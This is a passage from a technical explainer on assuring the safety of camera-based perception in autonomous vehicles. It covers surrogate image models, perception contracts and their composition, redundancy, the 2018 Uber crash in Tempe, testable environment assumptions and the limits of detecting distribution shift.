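Akinwande and colleagues compared the surrogates' images with simulator images that they had not used to train their own models. In the table, pixel error is the root mean square error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is 1 for identical images.

| Images | Surrogate | Pixel error | SSIM |
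|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, color | GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, color | World model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The only complete result on the braking benchmark is for the surrogate with the lowest similarity. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the braking GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. The comparison may be unfair to these GANs, because the test images come from the same set of drives as the world model's training images, while the GANs' training data are unpublished. But even the color world model has a pixel error of about 30 brightness levels out of 256.

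All these scores compare one computer-generated image with another. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

### A valid proof and a crash

The car in the earlier example drives at 20 m/s, checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and brakes once the estimate is at most 30 meters. It needs 25 meters to stop. Suppose an engineer trains a surrogate on images with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon, and a tool proves that perception never overestimates the distance by more than 1 meter on any image the surrogate can generate. The proof is correct, so on these images the car brakes no later than the first check where the obstacle is at most 29 meters away. Since the car moves 2 meters between checks, it still has more than 27 meters left when it brakes, which is enough to stop.

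One evening the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, straight ahead. Glare hides the lower edge of the obstacle, and perception overestimates the distance by 6 meters. The car starts braking between 22 and 24 meters from the obstacle and hits it at 4 to 7 m/s. The surrogate never produces such an image, so the crash does not contradict the proof. Tests on more images from the original dataset would not have revealed the problem either.

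Extending the latent's range to 0 degrees helps only if the surrogate renders a low sun correctly. The color world model learned from 150 of the 240 drives. If the sun altitudes in those drives were spread evenly, only about eight drives had the sun below 5 degrees. Interpolating between so few examples is risky. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that even small changes in the sun's altitude can strongly affect perception in CARLA tests with an altered stop sign and the sun straight ahead.

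For the proof to carry over to the real car, it would be enough that:

for every s and every e in E, there is a z in Z with h(g(s, e)) = h(ĝ(s, z))

Every estimate from the real camera would then also occur with the surrogate, so the proof would cover every step the real car can take. The images need not match. In effect, the surrogate defines a perception contract, where M(s) contains every estimate h(ĝ(s, z)) with z in Z. The verification tool proves that this contract is correct, but not that the real camera conforms to it.

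The braking car does not need exact equality. It tolerates an overestimate of 3 meters, and perception overestimates by at most 1 meter on the surrogate's images. The estimate from the real image may therefore exceed the estimate from the surrogate's image by up to 2 meters. In the evening glare the difference is at least 5 meters, which a single test drive in low sun could have exposed. If 59 independent drives all stay within the 2-meter limit, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of drives under the same mix of conditions will too.

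*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for another part of the loop. It bounds, with a stated confidence, how much a simulated system's expected motion differs from the actual system's for each state and action. Geng and colleagues propose a statistical bound on the difference between the surrogate's runs and the real system's, but leave it to future work.

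### Comparing estimates instead of images

An average image score can hide the glare problem even if the test set includes glare, just as an average error rate can hide failures in fog, because the score ignores where in the image an error occurs. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) added artificial glare to the input of AutoVLA, a driving model. Glare over the hazard raised the collision rate from 16.1 to 19.9 percent. The same glare at the same height on the far side of the image changed the rate by −0.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. The two altered images differ from the original by about the same amount on average, so their average image scores would be similar.

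Geng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that greater image similarity does not always mean greater safety. They trained two deterministic models for the hill-climbing mountain car. The first learned only to reproduce images, with more weight on the pixels that affect the controller. The second also learned to make the controller choose the same action as it does on the real image.

| Surrogate | Image error | Action error | Deviation from the real run (% of range) |
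|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.0480 | 0.311 | 3.52 |
| Trained on images only | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05 |
| Trained on images and actions | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07 |

The first model's images were 20 times as accurate as the GAN's, but its runs deviated from the real ones almost as much as the GAN's did. The second model's images were slightly less accurate than the first's, but its runs deviated less than 1/40 as much. The effect was much weaker on the other three tasks, and on one, pole balancing, training on actions slightly increased the deviation.

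Developers of camera simulators have also begun to judge synthetic images by how perception networks respond to them. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) compares a perception network's outputs on paired real and synthetic images, rather than the pixels. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tests its generated street scenes with detectors trained on real images, because image scores do not show whether a detector responds the same way to real and generated images.

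The error in the estimate is therefore the better measure for a safety argument, but its average is not enough. Akinwande and colleagues also plot the distances that perception estimates from the original and generated images, but they show only the median and the middle half of the values. A rare overestimate of 6 meters would not appear in such a plot. An engineer should report the largest overestimate in each run, especially in the states where the controller has to act.

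Image similarity does not depend on the perception network, so image scores remain valid after the network is retrained, while an engineer has to repeat a comparison of estimates. Geng and colleagues also found that too much weight on the actions produces a surrogate that fits one controller instead of the camera. It makes sense to use image scores to find scenes that the surrogate renders badly, and then compare estimates to decide whether the errors matter.

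If perception reports a distance and testers can measure the true distance, they can compare the two directly, so a perception contract needs no surrogate. The surrogate is most useful for a network that maps images straight to steering or braking, because such a network outputs no estimate whose error a contract could limit. Testers then have to compare the surrogate with the real camera by the actions that result, such as the difference in braking force for the same true state.

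## Combining contracts across components

Different teams or suppliers usually build a car's camera network, controller and brakes, and replace them at different times. If each component has a contract, an engineer can check whether the contracts together imply the safety requirement, without analyzing the whole car again after every change. The contracts combine only if each component's guarantee implies what the next component assumes.

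### A chain of three contracts

The braking car from earlier has three such components. At a fixed speed of 20 m/s, four quantities connect them:

- T, the time between two distance estimates
- e, the largest amount by which perception overestimates the distance
- b, the true distance to the obstacle when braking starts
- m, the distance left when the car has stopped, where a negative value means a collision

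| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visibility of at least 100 m | T ≤ 0.1 s and e ≤ 2.6 m |
| Controller | T ≤ 0.1 s | b ≥ 28 − e |
| Brake | Dry road | m ≥ b − 25 |

The controller brakes when the estimate is at most 30 meters, and the car may travel 2 meters between estimates, so b is at least 28 − e. Perception's guarantee about T implies the controller's assumption, so the contracts can be combined. Combining their guarantees gives m ≥ 28 − 2.6 − 25 = 0.4. In good visibility on a dry road, the car stops at least 0.4 meters before the obstacle.

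Suppose a supplier delivers a new network that is just as accurate but needs 0.2 seconds per estimate. The car may then travel 4 meters between estimates and start braking only 23.4 meters from the obstacle, which is too late. Each component still satisfies its own contract, the controller only because its assumption is false, and no accuracy test would reveal the problem. Different reference points can cause the same problem. If perception measures from the camera and the controller from a bumper 1.5 meters further forward, an overestimate of 2.6 meters becomes 4.1 meters.

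### Refinement and quotient

To compare the combined contract with the safety requirement, an engineer checks whether it refines the requirement. A contract (A, G) refines a contract (A′, G′) if:

- A′ implies A
- A′ and G together imply G′

One contract refines another if it applies wherever the other does and guarantees at least as much there. If the requirement is m ≥ 0 on a dry road with at least 150 meters of visibility, the chain refines it because the chain requires less visibility than that and guarantees m ≥ 0.4.

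The quotient works backward from the system's contract and the contracts of all components but one to find what the missing component must guarantee. If perception is missing, the other two contracts give m ≥ 3 − e, so perception must deliver T ≤ 0.1 and e ≤ 3, the same tolerance that the invariant gave earlier for 20 m/s. If the brake is missing and perception guarantees e ≤ 2.6, the brake must stop the car within 25.4 meters, which requires a deceleration of at least 7.9 m/s². The quotient is the weakest contract that works, so a supplier may also deliver a component that guarantees more.

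*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that carries out these operations. The tool removes internal quantities such as b, so the resulting contract refers only to the system's inputs and outputs. If one component's guarantee is too weak for the next one's assumption, the tool narrows the assumption of the whole system where it can. In one example, the first component accepts inputs up to 2 and never outputs more than it receives, while the second accepts only inputs up to 1, so the combined system accepts inputs up to 1.

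The version of Pacti in that paper handles only linear inequalities, so it cannot express a stopping distance of v²/16. Choosing different quantities often helps. The controller's contract can instead use the reserve c, the distance at the start of braking minus the stopping distance. If it does, the controller's guarantee is c ≥ 5 − 0.1v − e, the brake's is m ≥ c, and the quotient is e ≤ 5 − 0.1v at every speed.

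Incer and colleagues also use the quotient to derive detection rates. Their car has to respond correctly to whatever is at a crosswalk, which may be a pedestrian, another object or nothing. When a pedestrian is there, the system's contract requires a correct response with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where the distance d is between 1 and 10. By analyzing a Markov chain, they found that the controller responds correctly with probability at least 1.58p − 0.622 if perception recognizes pedestrians with probability p ≥ 0.6. The quotient requires:

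p ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and p ≥ 0.6

The detector must therefore recognize 96 percent of pedestrians at d = 1 and 71 percent at d = 5. These rates are low because the system's contract requires a probability of only about 0.5 at d = 5 and zero at d = 10. If the contract required 0.99 at every distance, p would have to be at least (0.99 + 0.622)/1.58 = 1.02, which is impossible. Even with perfect detection, the controller's contract guarantees only 0.958, so the engineer would have to improve the controller or find a tighter bound for it.

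### Loops and conflicting demands

Perception and control depend on each other, so combining their contracts carelessly is unsound. Suppose perception guarantees accurate estimates as long as the car is within 1.2 meters of the lane center, and the controller guarantees that the car stays within 1.2 meters as long as the estimates are accurate. Each guarantee implies the other component's assumption. But if the car is more than 1.2 meters from the center and the estimates are wrong, neither component violates its contract.

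The argument becomes valid if the car starts near the center and each guarantee depends only on the previous step, as in a proof with an invariant. Pacti returns an error when two components take each other's outputs as inputs and both make assumptions about those inputs. The user has to break the loop, for instance by giving each time step its own variables.

A single controller may also have to satisfy a separate contract for every road user nearby, and these contracts can conflict. If one requires the car to steer left, away from a truck, and another requires it to steer right, away from a cyclist, no controller can satisfy both. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) avoid such conflicts by defining the required response relative to the car's own route. The contract for each nearby car can require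 only braking along the route or a limit on sideways movement, and these requirements never contradict each other.

### Adding probabilities

If two contracts hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then by the union bound both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if perception and the brake each meet their contract in 99 percent of runs, both do so in at least 98 percent of runs. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 98.01 percent, but this requires the failures to be independent.

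If ten contracts each hold with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is at least 0.900, which is one minus the sum of their failure probabilities. Assuming independence and multiplying gives 0.904, so the assumption adds little here. With either method, the probabilities must refer to the same set of runs. A perception result from highway drives and a brake result from a test track can't be combined into a guarantee for either setting.

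Independence matters far more when components back each other up, as with the redundant programs that Butler and Finelli examined.

### Redundant sensors and shared causes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that nearly independent sensing subsystems greatly reduce the data needed for validation. To see why, suppose three subsystems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and the car follows the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same hour. With independent failures, the probability is about:

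3 · (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

By the 3/n rule, directly demonstrating a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour takes 10 billion hours of driving without a failure. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each of the three subsystems takes only 300,000 hours, and one vehicle can test all three at the same time.

A single cause, such as a power fault or spray that blinds both camera and laser, can disable at least two subsystems at once. If such a cause has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it accounts for only 1 percent of each affected subsystem's failures, but it makes the majority fail more than 300 times as often as the calculation predicts. There is a 97 percent chance that it never occurs in 300,000 hours of testing. Showing by testing alone that shared causes are no more frequent than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour takes the same 10 billion hours that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

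The argument for redundancy is only as good as the reasons for believing that the subsystems fail separately. Separate failure is more likely when the subsystems use different physical principles, power supplies, software and training data. Three networks trained on the same images provide weak redundancy, because all three may fail on a scene unlike any in those images.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

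Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver to combine different kinds of evidence in one argument. The user first declares each component's interface, which consists of its inputs from and outputs to other components, sensor readings, actions on the world and internal state. Contracts are formulas in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "at the next step".

The evidence for a contract can take three forms:

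- Simulated runs give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, with a stated confidence.
- A proof that the program Lean has checked gives probability 1.
- An assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, gives whatever probability the user enters.

ScenicProver adds probabilities as above and multiplies confidences, assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption barely changes the combined confidence. For two results with 99.9 percent confidence each, the combined confidence is 99.8001 percent with independence and at least 99.8 percent without it.

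In the emergency-braking example, perception reports the median of the radar, laser and camera distances. If two of the three values are within 0.1 meters of the truth, the median of all three is too. Perception is therefore accurate to 0.1 meters, whatever the camera reports, when the lead car is wide enough for the radar's guarantee to hold and the air is clear enough for the laser's. This proof uses no probabilities and covers about 35 percent of the scenes.

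To use it, Vin and colleagues introduce the weak merge operator. From contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), it produces a contract that assumes A₁ or A₂ and guarantees G₁ or G₂. If p₁ is the probability that the first contract holds in scenes where A₁ is true, and p₂ the probability that the second holds in all other scenes, the merged contract holds with probability at least:

p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁))

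A proof for 35 percent of the scenes and a test result of 93.3 percent for the rest combine to give about 95.7 percent. The rule for contracts that must hold at the same time would give only 93.3 percent. The contracts being merged should have the same or nearly the same guarantees, because merging "accurate to 0.1 meters" with "accurate to 5 meters" guarantees only accuracy to 5 meters.

The simulator then has to run only the scenes outside the specifications. The results after eight hours of testing were:

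| System | Scenes covered by proof | Guarantee without weak merge | Guarantee with weak merge | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the emergency brake, Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes with the new method gave a better guarantee than eight hours of testing the whole system. The new guarantee of 94.59 percent combines 95.59 percent for perception with an assumed 99 percent for the brake. The baseline used the same brake assumption and controller proof, so the entire gain comes from perception.

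For the drone, no run failed with either method. The baseline had 1,752 successful runs, while the new method simulated 1,738 and counted another 1,980 scenes as successful because of the proof. With about twice as many successes, the new method's bound on the failure rate is about half as large.

The figures for the emergency brake are harder to reconcile. If the simulated radar and laser meet their specifications, both methods should estimate the same success rate for perception. The baseline's estimate was 93.9 percent and the other method's was 96.4 percent, too large a difference to be chance. Perception succeeded in 94.6 percent of the runs outside the specifications, so the baseline's estimate implies that it failed in about 7 percent of the runs inside them, where according to the proof it never fails. Either the simulated sensors do not meet their specifications, or the two sets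 of runs differ in some other way. Most of the 3-point gain comes from the difference between the two estimates, and only about half a point from the larger number of scenes. An engineer who assumes a manufacturer's specification should run at least some tests in the conditions it covers.

The guarantees apply only to the simulated systems, and a brake that may fail in 5 percent of runs is far from fit for the road. The more lasting contribution is the assurance case that ScenicProver produces, which lists every proof, test and assumption behind the final number. Writing proofs is also getting faster. Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the emergency brake by hand, which took considerable time, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so users don't have to trust the tool that wrote it.

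### A new controller visits different states

Vin and colleagues name an important advantage of separate contracts, which is that engineers have to retest only the components they change. This is true if the other components have been proved to meet their contracts for every input. But if perception was only tested, engineers may have to retest it when they change the controller, because the old controller determined which states the vehicle visited during the test.

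The effect can be large. TaxiNet, the taxiing network, reported the correct position interval for 84 percent of the images from the center of the taxiway, but for only 37 percent of those from the left. If a controller keeps the aircraft centered 95 percent of the time and lets it drift left otherwise, TaxiNet is right 82 percent of the time. If a new controller saves steering effort by letting the aircraft drift left 40 percent of the time, TaxiNet's accuracy falls to 65 percent. A contract that requires 80 percent accuracy holds with the old controller and fails with the new one, although the network is unchanged.

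A contract that sets a separate limit for each state is more likely to remain valid when the controller changes, because it does not depend on how often the vehicle visits each state. The tests must still include every state that the new controller can reach, and the state must include everything about the vehicle's motion that affects the image. For example, a controller that brakes harder tilts the front of the car further down, so the camera records a different image at the same distance and speed. If the contract defines the state only by distance and speed, the old tests do not cover the new controller.

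The perception contract should list the range of states it covers as an assumption, and the controller's contract should guarantee that the system stays within that range. When either component changes, the engineer can check whether the two contracts still match before deciding what to retest.

### Joining one stretch of road to the next

Contracts can also be combined over time, with one for each part of a journey. Watson and colleagues did this for taxiing in bright and dark conditions and for a simulated racing car. They divided the car's tracks into left turns, right turns and straight segments. Each segment has an entry condition and an exit condition on the probability distribution of the car's state, and a limit ε on the probability of failure.

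If each exit condition implies the next entry condition, the bound for the blocks of a taxiing run also applies here. It multiplies the segments' probabilities of success but does not require independence, because each segment's limit holds for every distribution that satisfies its entry condition, including the distribution after the car has only just completed the previous segment safely.

The results show why the conditions are necessary. For a car that starts in the middle and faces straight ahead with probability at least 0.9, the worst-case probabilities of failure were:

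| Track | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Four straight segments | 0.00 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 |
| Four left turns | 0.338 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

One left turn after a right turn and two straight segments is more dangerous than four left turns in a row. A single failure rate for left turns could not explain this. The right turn probably leaves the car in a position that makes the left turn difficult, since starting on the right side raised the failure probability for four left turns to 0.804.

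The developers need test data only for each type of segment, not for each track, and combining the results takes almost no time, but the bound is loose when the order of the segments is unknown. For tracks with only right turns and straight segments, the smallest useful ε was 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.43 for four segments, compared with the 0.069 calculated for four right turns. Including left turns raised ε to 0.74. The analysis also assumes that the controller always has correct information about which type of segment it is on.

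### Finding the component at fault

When a system fails, component contracts can help locate the cause. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote contracts for a car on a simulated highway. Perception had to place other cars in the correct lane and within 2 meters of their true position. The controller had to brake whenever the estimated distance was at most the braking distance plus 1 meter. A third set of contracts described how the cars move. A program proved within seconds that, in a simplified model, these contracts together rule out a crash.

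They then ran InterFuser, an openly available driving network, in 288 simulated scenes and compared its behavior with the contracts. The car crashed in 62 runs. During the dangerous moments just before the crash, perception violated its contract in 58 of these runs, the controller in 52, and both in 51, so at least one violated its contract in 59.

In the remaining three runs, neither did, which the proof rules out if the simulation matches the model. Goyal and colleagues traced this to their definition of a crash. Another vehicle had hit the car from behind and dragged it along, and the crash sensor recorded this as the car's own collision. Without the proof, these runs would have looked like ordinary failures of the network.

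Better perception alone might not have prevented most of the crashes, because the controller often violated its own contract by failing to brake when the estimates it received indicated danger. When Goyal and colleagues divided the controller into a planning part and a braking part, both parts violated their contracts in most of the crashes. Perception also violated its contract in 169 runs overall, far more than the 62 that ended in a crash. Some of these violations may be near misses and others may mean that the contract is too strict, so an engineer has to examine them before retraining anything.

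### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her, but did not predict that she would cross its path until it was too late (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

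To predict where an object would go, the software used its class and its earlier positions. When perception changed the class, the software discarded the earlier positions for this purpose. These are the main changes:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
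| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The failure can be described as a missing contract, although the NTSB does not use that term. Path prediction needed a continuous record of each object's positions, but perception did not guarantee one. A contract could require perception to pass on all of an object's recorded positions for as long as it tracks the same physical object, whatever class it assigns. A developer can test this by changing the class labels in a recorded drive and checking that the record of positions stays complete. The Apollo driving system had a similar gap in the simulations with artificial perception errors.

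The car still had time to stop when the class changed to bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact. It was about 50 meters away, moving at 20 m/s, and needed about 42 meters to stop within the software's own braking limits.

However, keeping the record might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had stayed the same long enough for the software to use earlier positions, but it still predicted movement along the lane because it treated vehicles and bicycles as following their lanes. It also assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed how the software handled earlier positions and which goals it assigned. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. The new software included several changes, so the simulation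 does not show how much each contributed.

A second assumption, that the human operator would intervene in an emergency, also had no guarantee behind it. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on her to act. It did not alert her when that second began, and she was looking down toward her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

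Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had equipped it with an emergency braking system that could have served as a backup, but Uber had switched that system off during automated driving. The Volvo system's radar and Uber's interfered with each other, which Uber fixed after the crash by changing the frequency of its own radars.

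## Stating environment assumptions and testing those that can be tested

The contracts for the braking car assume a dry road and at least 100 meters of visibility. The calculation behind them also assumes a level road, an exact speedometer and brakes that reach full force instantly, but the contracts don't state these assumptions. If any of them is false, the car can hit the obstacle even though the proof contains no error.

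### From the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate what an engineer proves from what the engineer wants to know. The proof concerns a model m of the system and the data x behind it, such as recorded drives or a trained network. The engineer wants to know about the real system w and the conditions e it meets in operation. If Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, G the guarantee about the real system, and A the assumption that links them, then:

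Ĝ(m, x) and A(w, e, m, x) imply G(w, e)

For the braking car, Ĝ is the claim that the modeled car stops in time, and G is the same claim about the real car. Ĝ stays true once proved, but G can still fail, for example on a steep hill. A has to rule out everything that could make G false while Ĝ is true. If A is false, the real car may still stop in time, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

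An engineer can work out A in three steps:

1. List every condition the argument uses, including those that appear in the model only as a constant or a simplification.
2. Rewrite each condition so that a measurement could show it to be false.
3. Sort the conditions by when someone could discover a violation: before use, during use, or at neither time.

Engineers can identify assumptions by going around the closed loop and asking what must be true for each formula to hold. For example, a deceleration of 8 m/s² depends on the tires, the road surface and the slope. Li and colleagues found 14 kinds of assumption in the literature, which make a good checklist. They include starting states, timing, the limits of brakes and motors, human behavior, faults and tampering, and the correctness of tools such as simulators.

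The second step excludes statements like "the camera works well in normal weather", which nobody can refute because the weather during any failure can be called abnormal. A testable statement names a quantity, a limit and the conditions. For example, with at least 100 meters of visibility and the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon, perception overestimates the distance by more than 2.6 meters on at most 5 percent of drives. Li and colleagues also point to a control method by Yang and Ozay that lets designers assume that at most k of any m successive measurements are missing. A single recorded drive can refute this assumption. The assumption also limits how many measurements can be missing in a row, which an average dropout rate does not.

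In the third step, an assumption counts as testable before use if a test could refute it and the result will probably still hold afterward. An example is an assumption about the car's stopping distance on a dry track with a given set of tires. An assumption is observable in use if the car's sensors can detect a violation early enough for the car to respond. Some assumptions are neither, such as the assumption that no child will run out from behind a parked van.

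Many assumptions fit more than one class and are worth splitting. "The road is dry" rules out both rain, which a sensor can detect, and a patch of oil, which it probably can't. After the split, only the assumption about oil remains in the third class.

### What researchers leave out

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, published from 2014 to 2024. They gave each assumption one or more labels, which fall into four groups:

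| Group | Share of labels | What the assumptions concern |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, how well it fits, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, people, faults, simulators and other tools |
| Physical | 18.7% | Dynamics, actuators, starting states, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

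Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety than of those behind feasibility or performance. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Most papers treated a network like any other smooth function, and the few that gave more detail typically described properties set during training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. As a result, a reader can't tell whether a particular network meets the conditions of the proof.

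These figures describe what researchers write, which may differ from what engineers check. The search required explicit guarantees, so it probably favored modeling work over studies of deployed perception. The broad label for simplifications may also include some perception assumptions, for instance when a paper models the whole camera as bounded noise. But readers of such a paper still don't learn in which weather or at which distances the noise bound is supposed to hold.

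Li and colleagues ask authors to state limits on noise, dropouts and delay, as well as minimum detection rates for safety-critical objects. They also want authors to show how their guarantees change as these limits tighten or loosen. A product contract should do the same, because an assumption that can be off by 20 percent without breaking the guarantee needs much less evidence than one that can be off by only 1 percent.

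### Hazards that tests never encounter

Suppose a hazard occurs on average once in 100,000 hours of driving. The probability that it never occurs in 10,000 hours of testing is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 500 hours a year would encounter it about five times a year.

The number of different hazards matters as much as how rare each one is. If there are 1,000 hazards of this kind, the car encounters one of them every 100 hours on average. A test of 10,000 hours reveals about 95 of them. Even if the developer fixes all 95, the car still encounters one of the remaining 905 about every 110 hours.

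No test can confirm that a list of hazards is complete, but test records can show that it is far from complete. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the probability that the next hazard to occur will be a new one. The estimate is the number of hazards seen exactly once, divided by the total number of occurrences. If about 90 of 100 occurrences are hazards seen only once, the next one has about a 90 percent probability of being new. A developer with such a record should not claim to know the relevant hazards.

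### What unlabeled images can reveal

Bounds from recorded drives assume no distribution shift, meaning that the data in operation follow the same distribution as the recorded data. Li and colleagues use this as an example of an assumption that a test can refute. But a shift can change the appearance of the images, the relation between an image and the true state, or both, and without labels engineers can detect only the change in appearance.

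For example, a repair shop might install a replacement camera whose focal length is 10 percent shorter. A car 27 meters away then looks as small as one 30 meters away did before, so perception overestimates the distance by 3 meters, which is the entire tolerance at 20 m/s. No single image looks wrong, because each could show a car farther away. The images as a whole also hardly change in traffic with cars at all distances.

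If a shift doesn't change the distribution of images, any test that uses only images will raise an alarm equally often with and without the shift, no matter how many images it uses. But one measurement with a target at a known distance would reveal the wrong camera.

If the distribution of images does change, the size of the change limits how quickly a test can detect it. Let δ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of images. For n independent images, every test satisfies:

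detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + n · δ

If a new kind of glare affects one image in 1,000, δ is at most 0.001. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent then needs at least 900 independent images to detect the glare 95 percent of the time. It would need more if the images were successive video frames, because those are not independent.

A test also can't check for every possible change at once. Suppose all k possible images are equally likely before a shift, and only an unknown half of them still occur afterward. A test can't distinguish the two cases until an image repeats, which becomes likely only after about √k images. The MNIST format allows 10^1888 possible images, so a repeat would become likely only after about 10^944. Practical tests therefore compare a few chosen features, such as brightness or the values of certain neurons, and miss any change that doesn't affect them.

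Even when a test detects a change, the cause may be unclear. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 90 percent of images that show one and in 10 percent of the others. In the city where it was tested, 10 percent of images show a pedestrian, so it reports a pedestrian in 18 percent of all images. In a new city, that figure is 26 percent. If the detector's error rates are unchanged, 20 percent of the images there show pedestrians. But if the share of images with pedestrians is still 10 percent, the detector's false-alarm rate has almost doubled, to 19 percent. Without labels from the new city, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

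### People who adapt to the system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They infer that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, though the usual calculation gives only 63 percent confidence in that claim. They add that the estimate may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

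The release causes the change, so more testing beforehand would not solve this problem. Pedestrians may likewise learn that the braking car always stops and step out in front of it at shorter distances than anyone did during testing. The developer can record these distances in operation and revise the assumption, but some people will have changed their behavior before the change appears in the record.

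### The probability that a model fits a new environment

If labeled runs from the new environment are available, an engineer can estimate how likely it is that the old model still applies. Peper and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. From recorded data, they build an interval Markov decision process, with a range for the probability of each estimate in each cell of the state space.
2. With the worst values in these ranges, a model checker calculates 1 − β, a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe.
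3. In the new environment, they count how often each estimate occurs in each cell. They start from a belief that treats all distributions of estimates as equally likely and update it with the counts. The share of this belief that falls within the old ranges is the probability that the model fits in that cell.

The first two steps give a nested guarantee, in which one probability statement contains another:

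Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability covers the randomness in a single run of the vehicle, and the outer one covers the randomness in the data the engineer collects. For the new environment, the probability 1 − γ that the model fits there replaces the outer one. Suppose 1 − γ is 0.9 and 1 − β is 0.99. Then, with a probability of at least 90 percent, at least 99 percent of runs in the new environment are safe. The guarantee does not cover the other 10 percent of cases, in which every run might fail.

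Reporting the two numbers separately is better than multiplying them, because a low 1 − β may mean the system needs improving or the grid needs to be finer, while a low 1 − γ means the model needs more data or has to be replaced with one of the new environment. Wider ranges make the model more likely to fit but lower the safety bound, because the model checker then takes the worst case over a larger set of possibilities.

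Peper and colleagues tested the method on their simulated waypoint task. In four datasets from the original environment, the reported probability of a fit was between 0.65 and 0.78, and every run succeeded. In ten environments where the estimates had an added bias of 2.45 to 3 units, the reported probability was zero, and between 2.5 and 50.5 percent of runs succeeded. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but these biases were larger than the goal's radius of 2 units. They left out smaller biases because they could not determine whether those environments were really outside the model, but engineers need the most help with such unclear cases.

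The reported probabilities are also medians over the cells, but the theorem requires the ranges to hold in all cells at once. Because the method updates its belief about each cell separately, the probability for the whole model is the product of the probabilities for all cells. With a probability of 0.78 in each of ten cells, the product is about 0.08. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median is therefore a useful warning signal, but it should not be used as the outer probability of the guarantee.

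The ranges from the first step have a similar problem. The algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a cell, but not among the cells. With 576 cells and α = 0.05, up to 29 cells on average could have a range that misses the true value. An engineer who wants the outer probability to cover the whole model should also divide α by the number of cells, which widens the ranges.

Even with these corrections, the guarantee holds only if the runs are independent, each estimate depends only on the current cell, and the dynamics are known. The method also assumes that the new environment stays as it was when the engineer collected the labeled runs. This replaces the assumption that the new environment is like the old one. It is weaker and easier to defend, but only continued checking can show whether it remains true.

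### The dispute over world models

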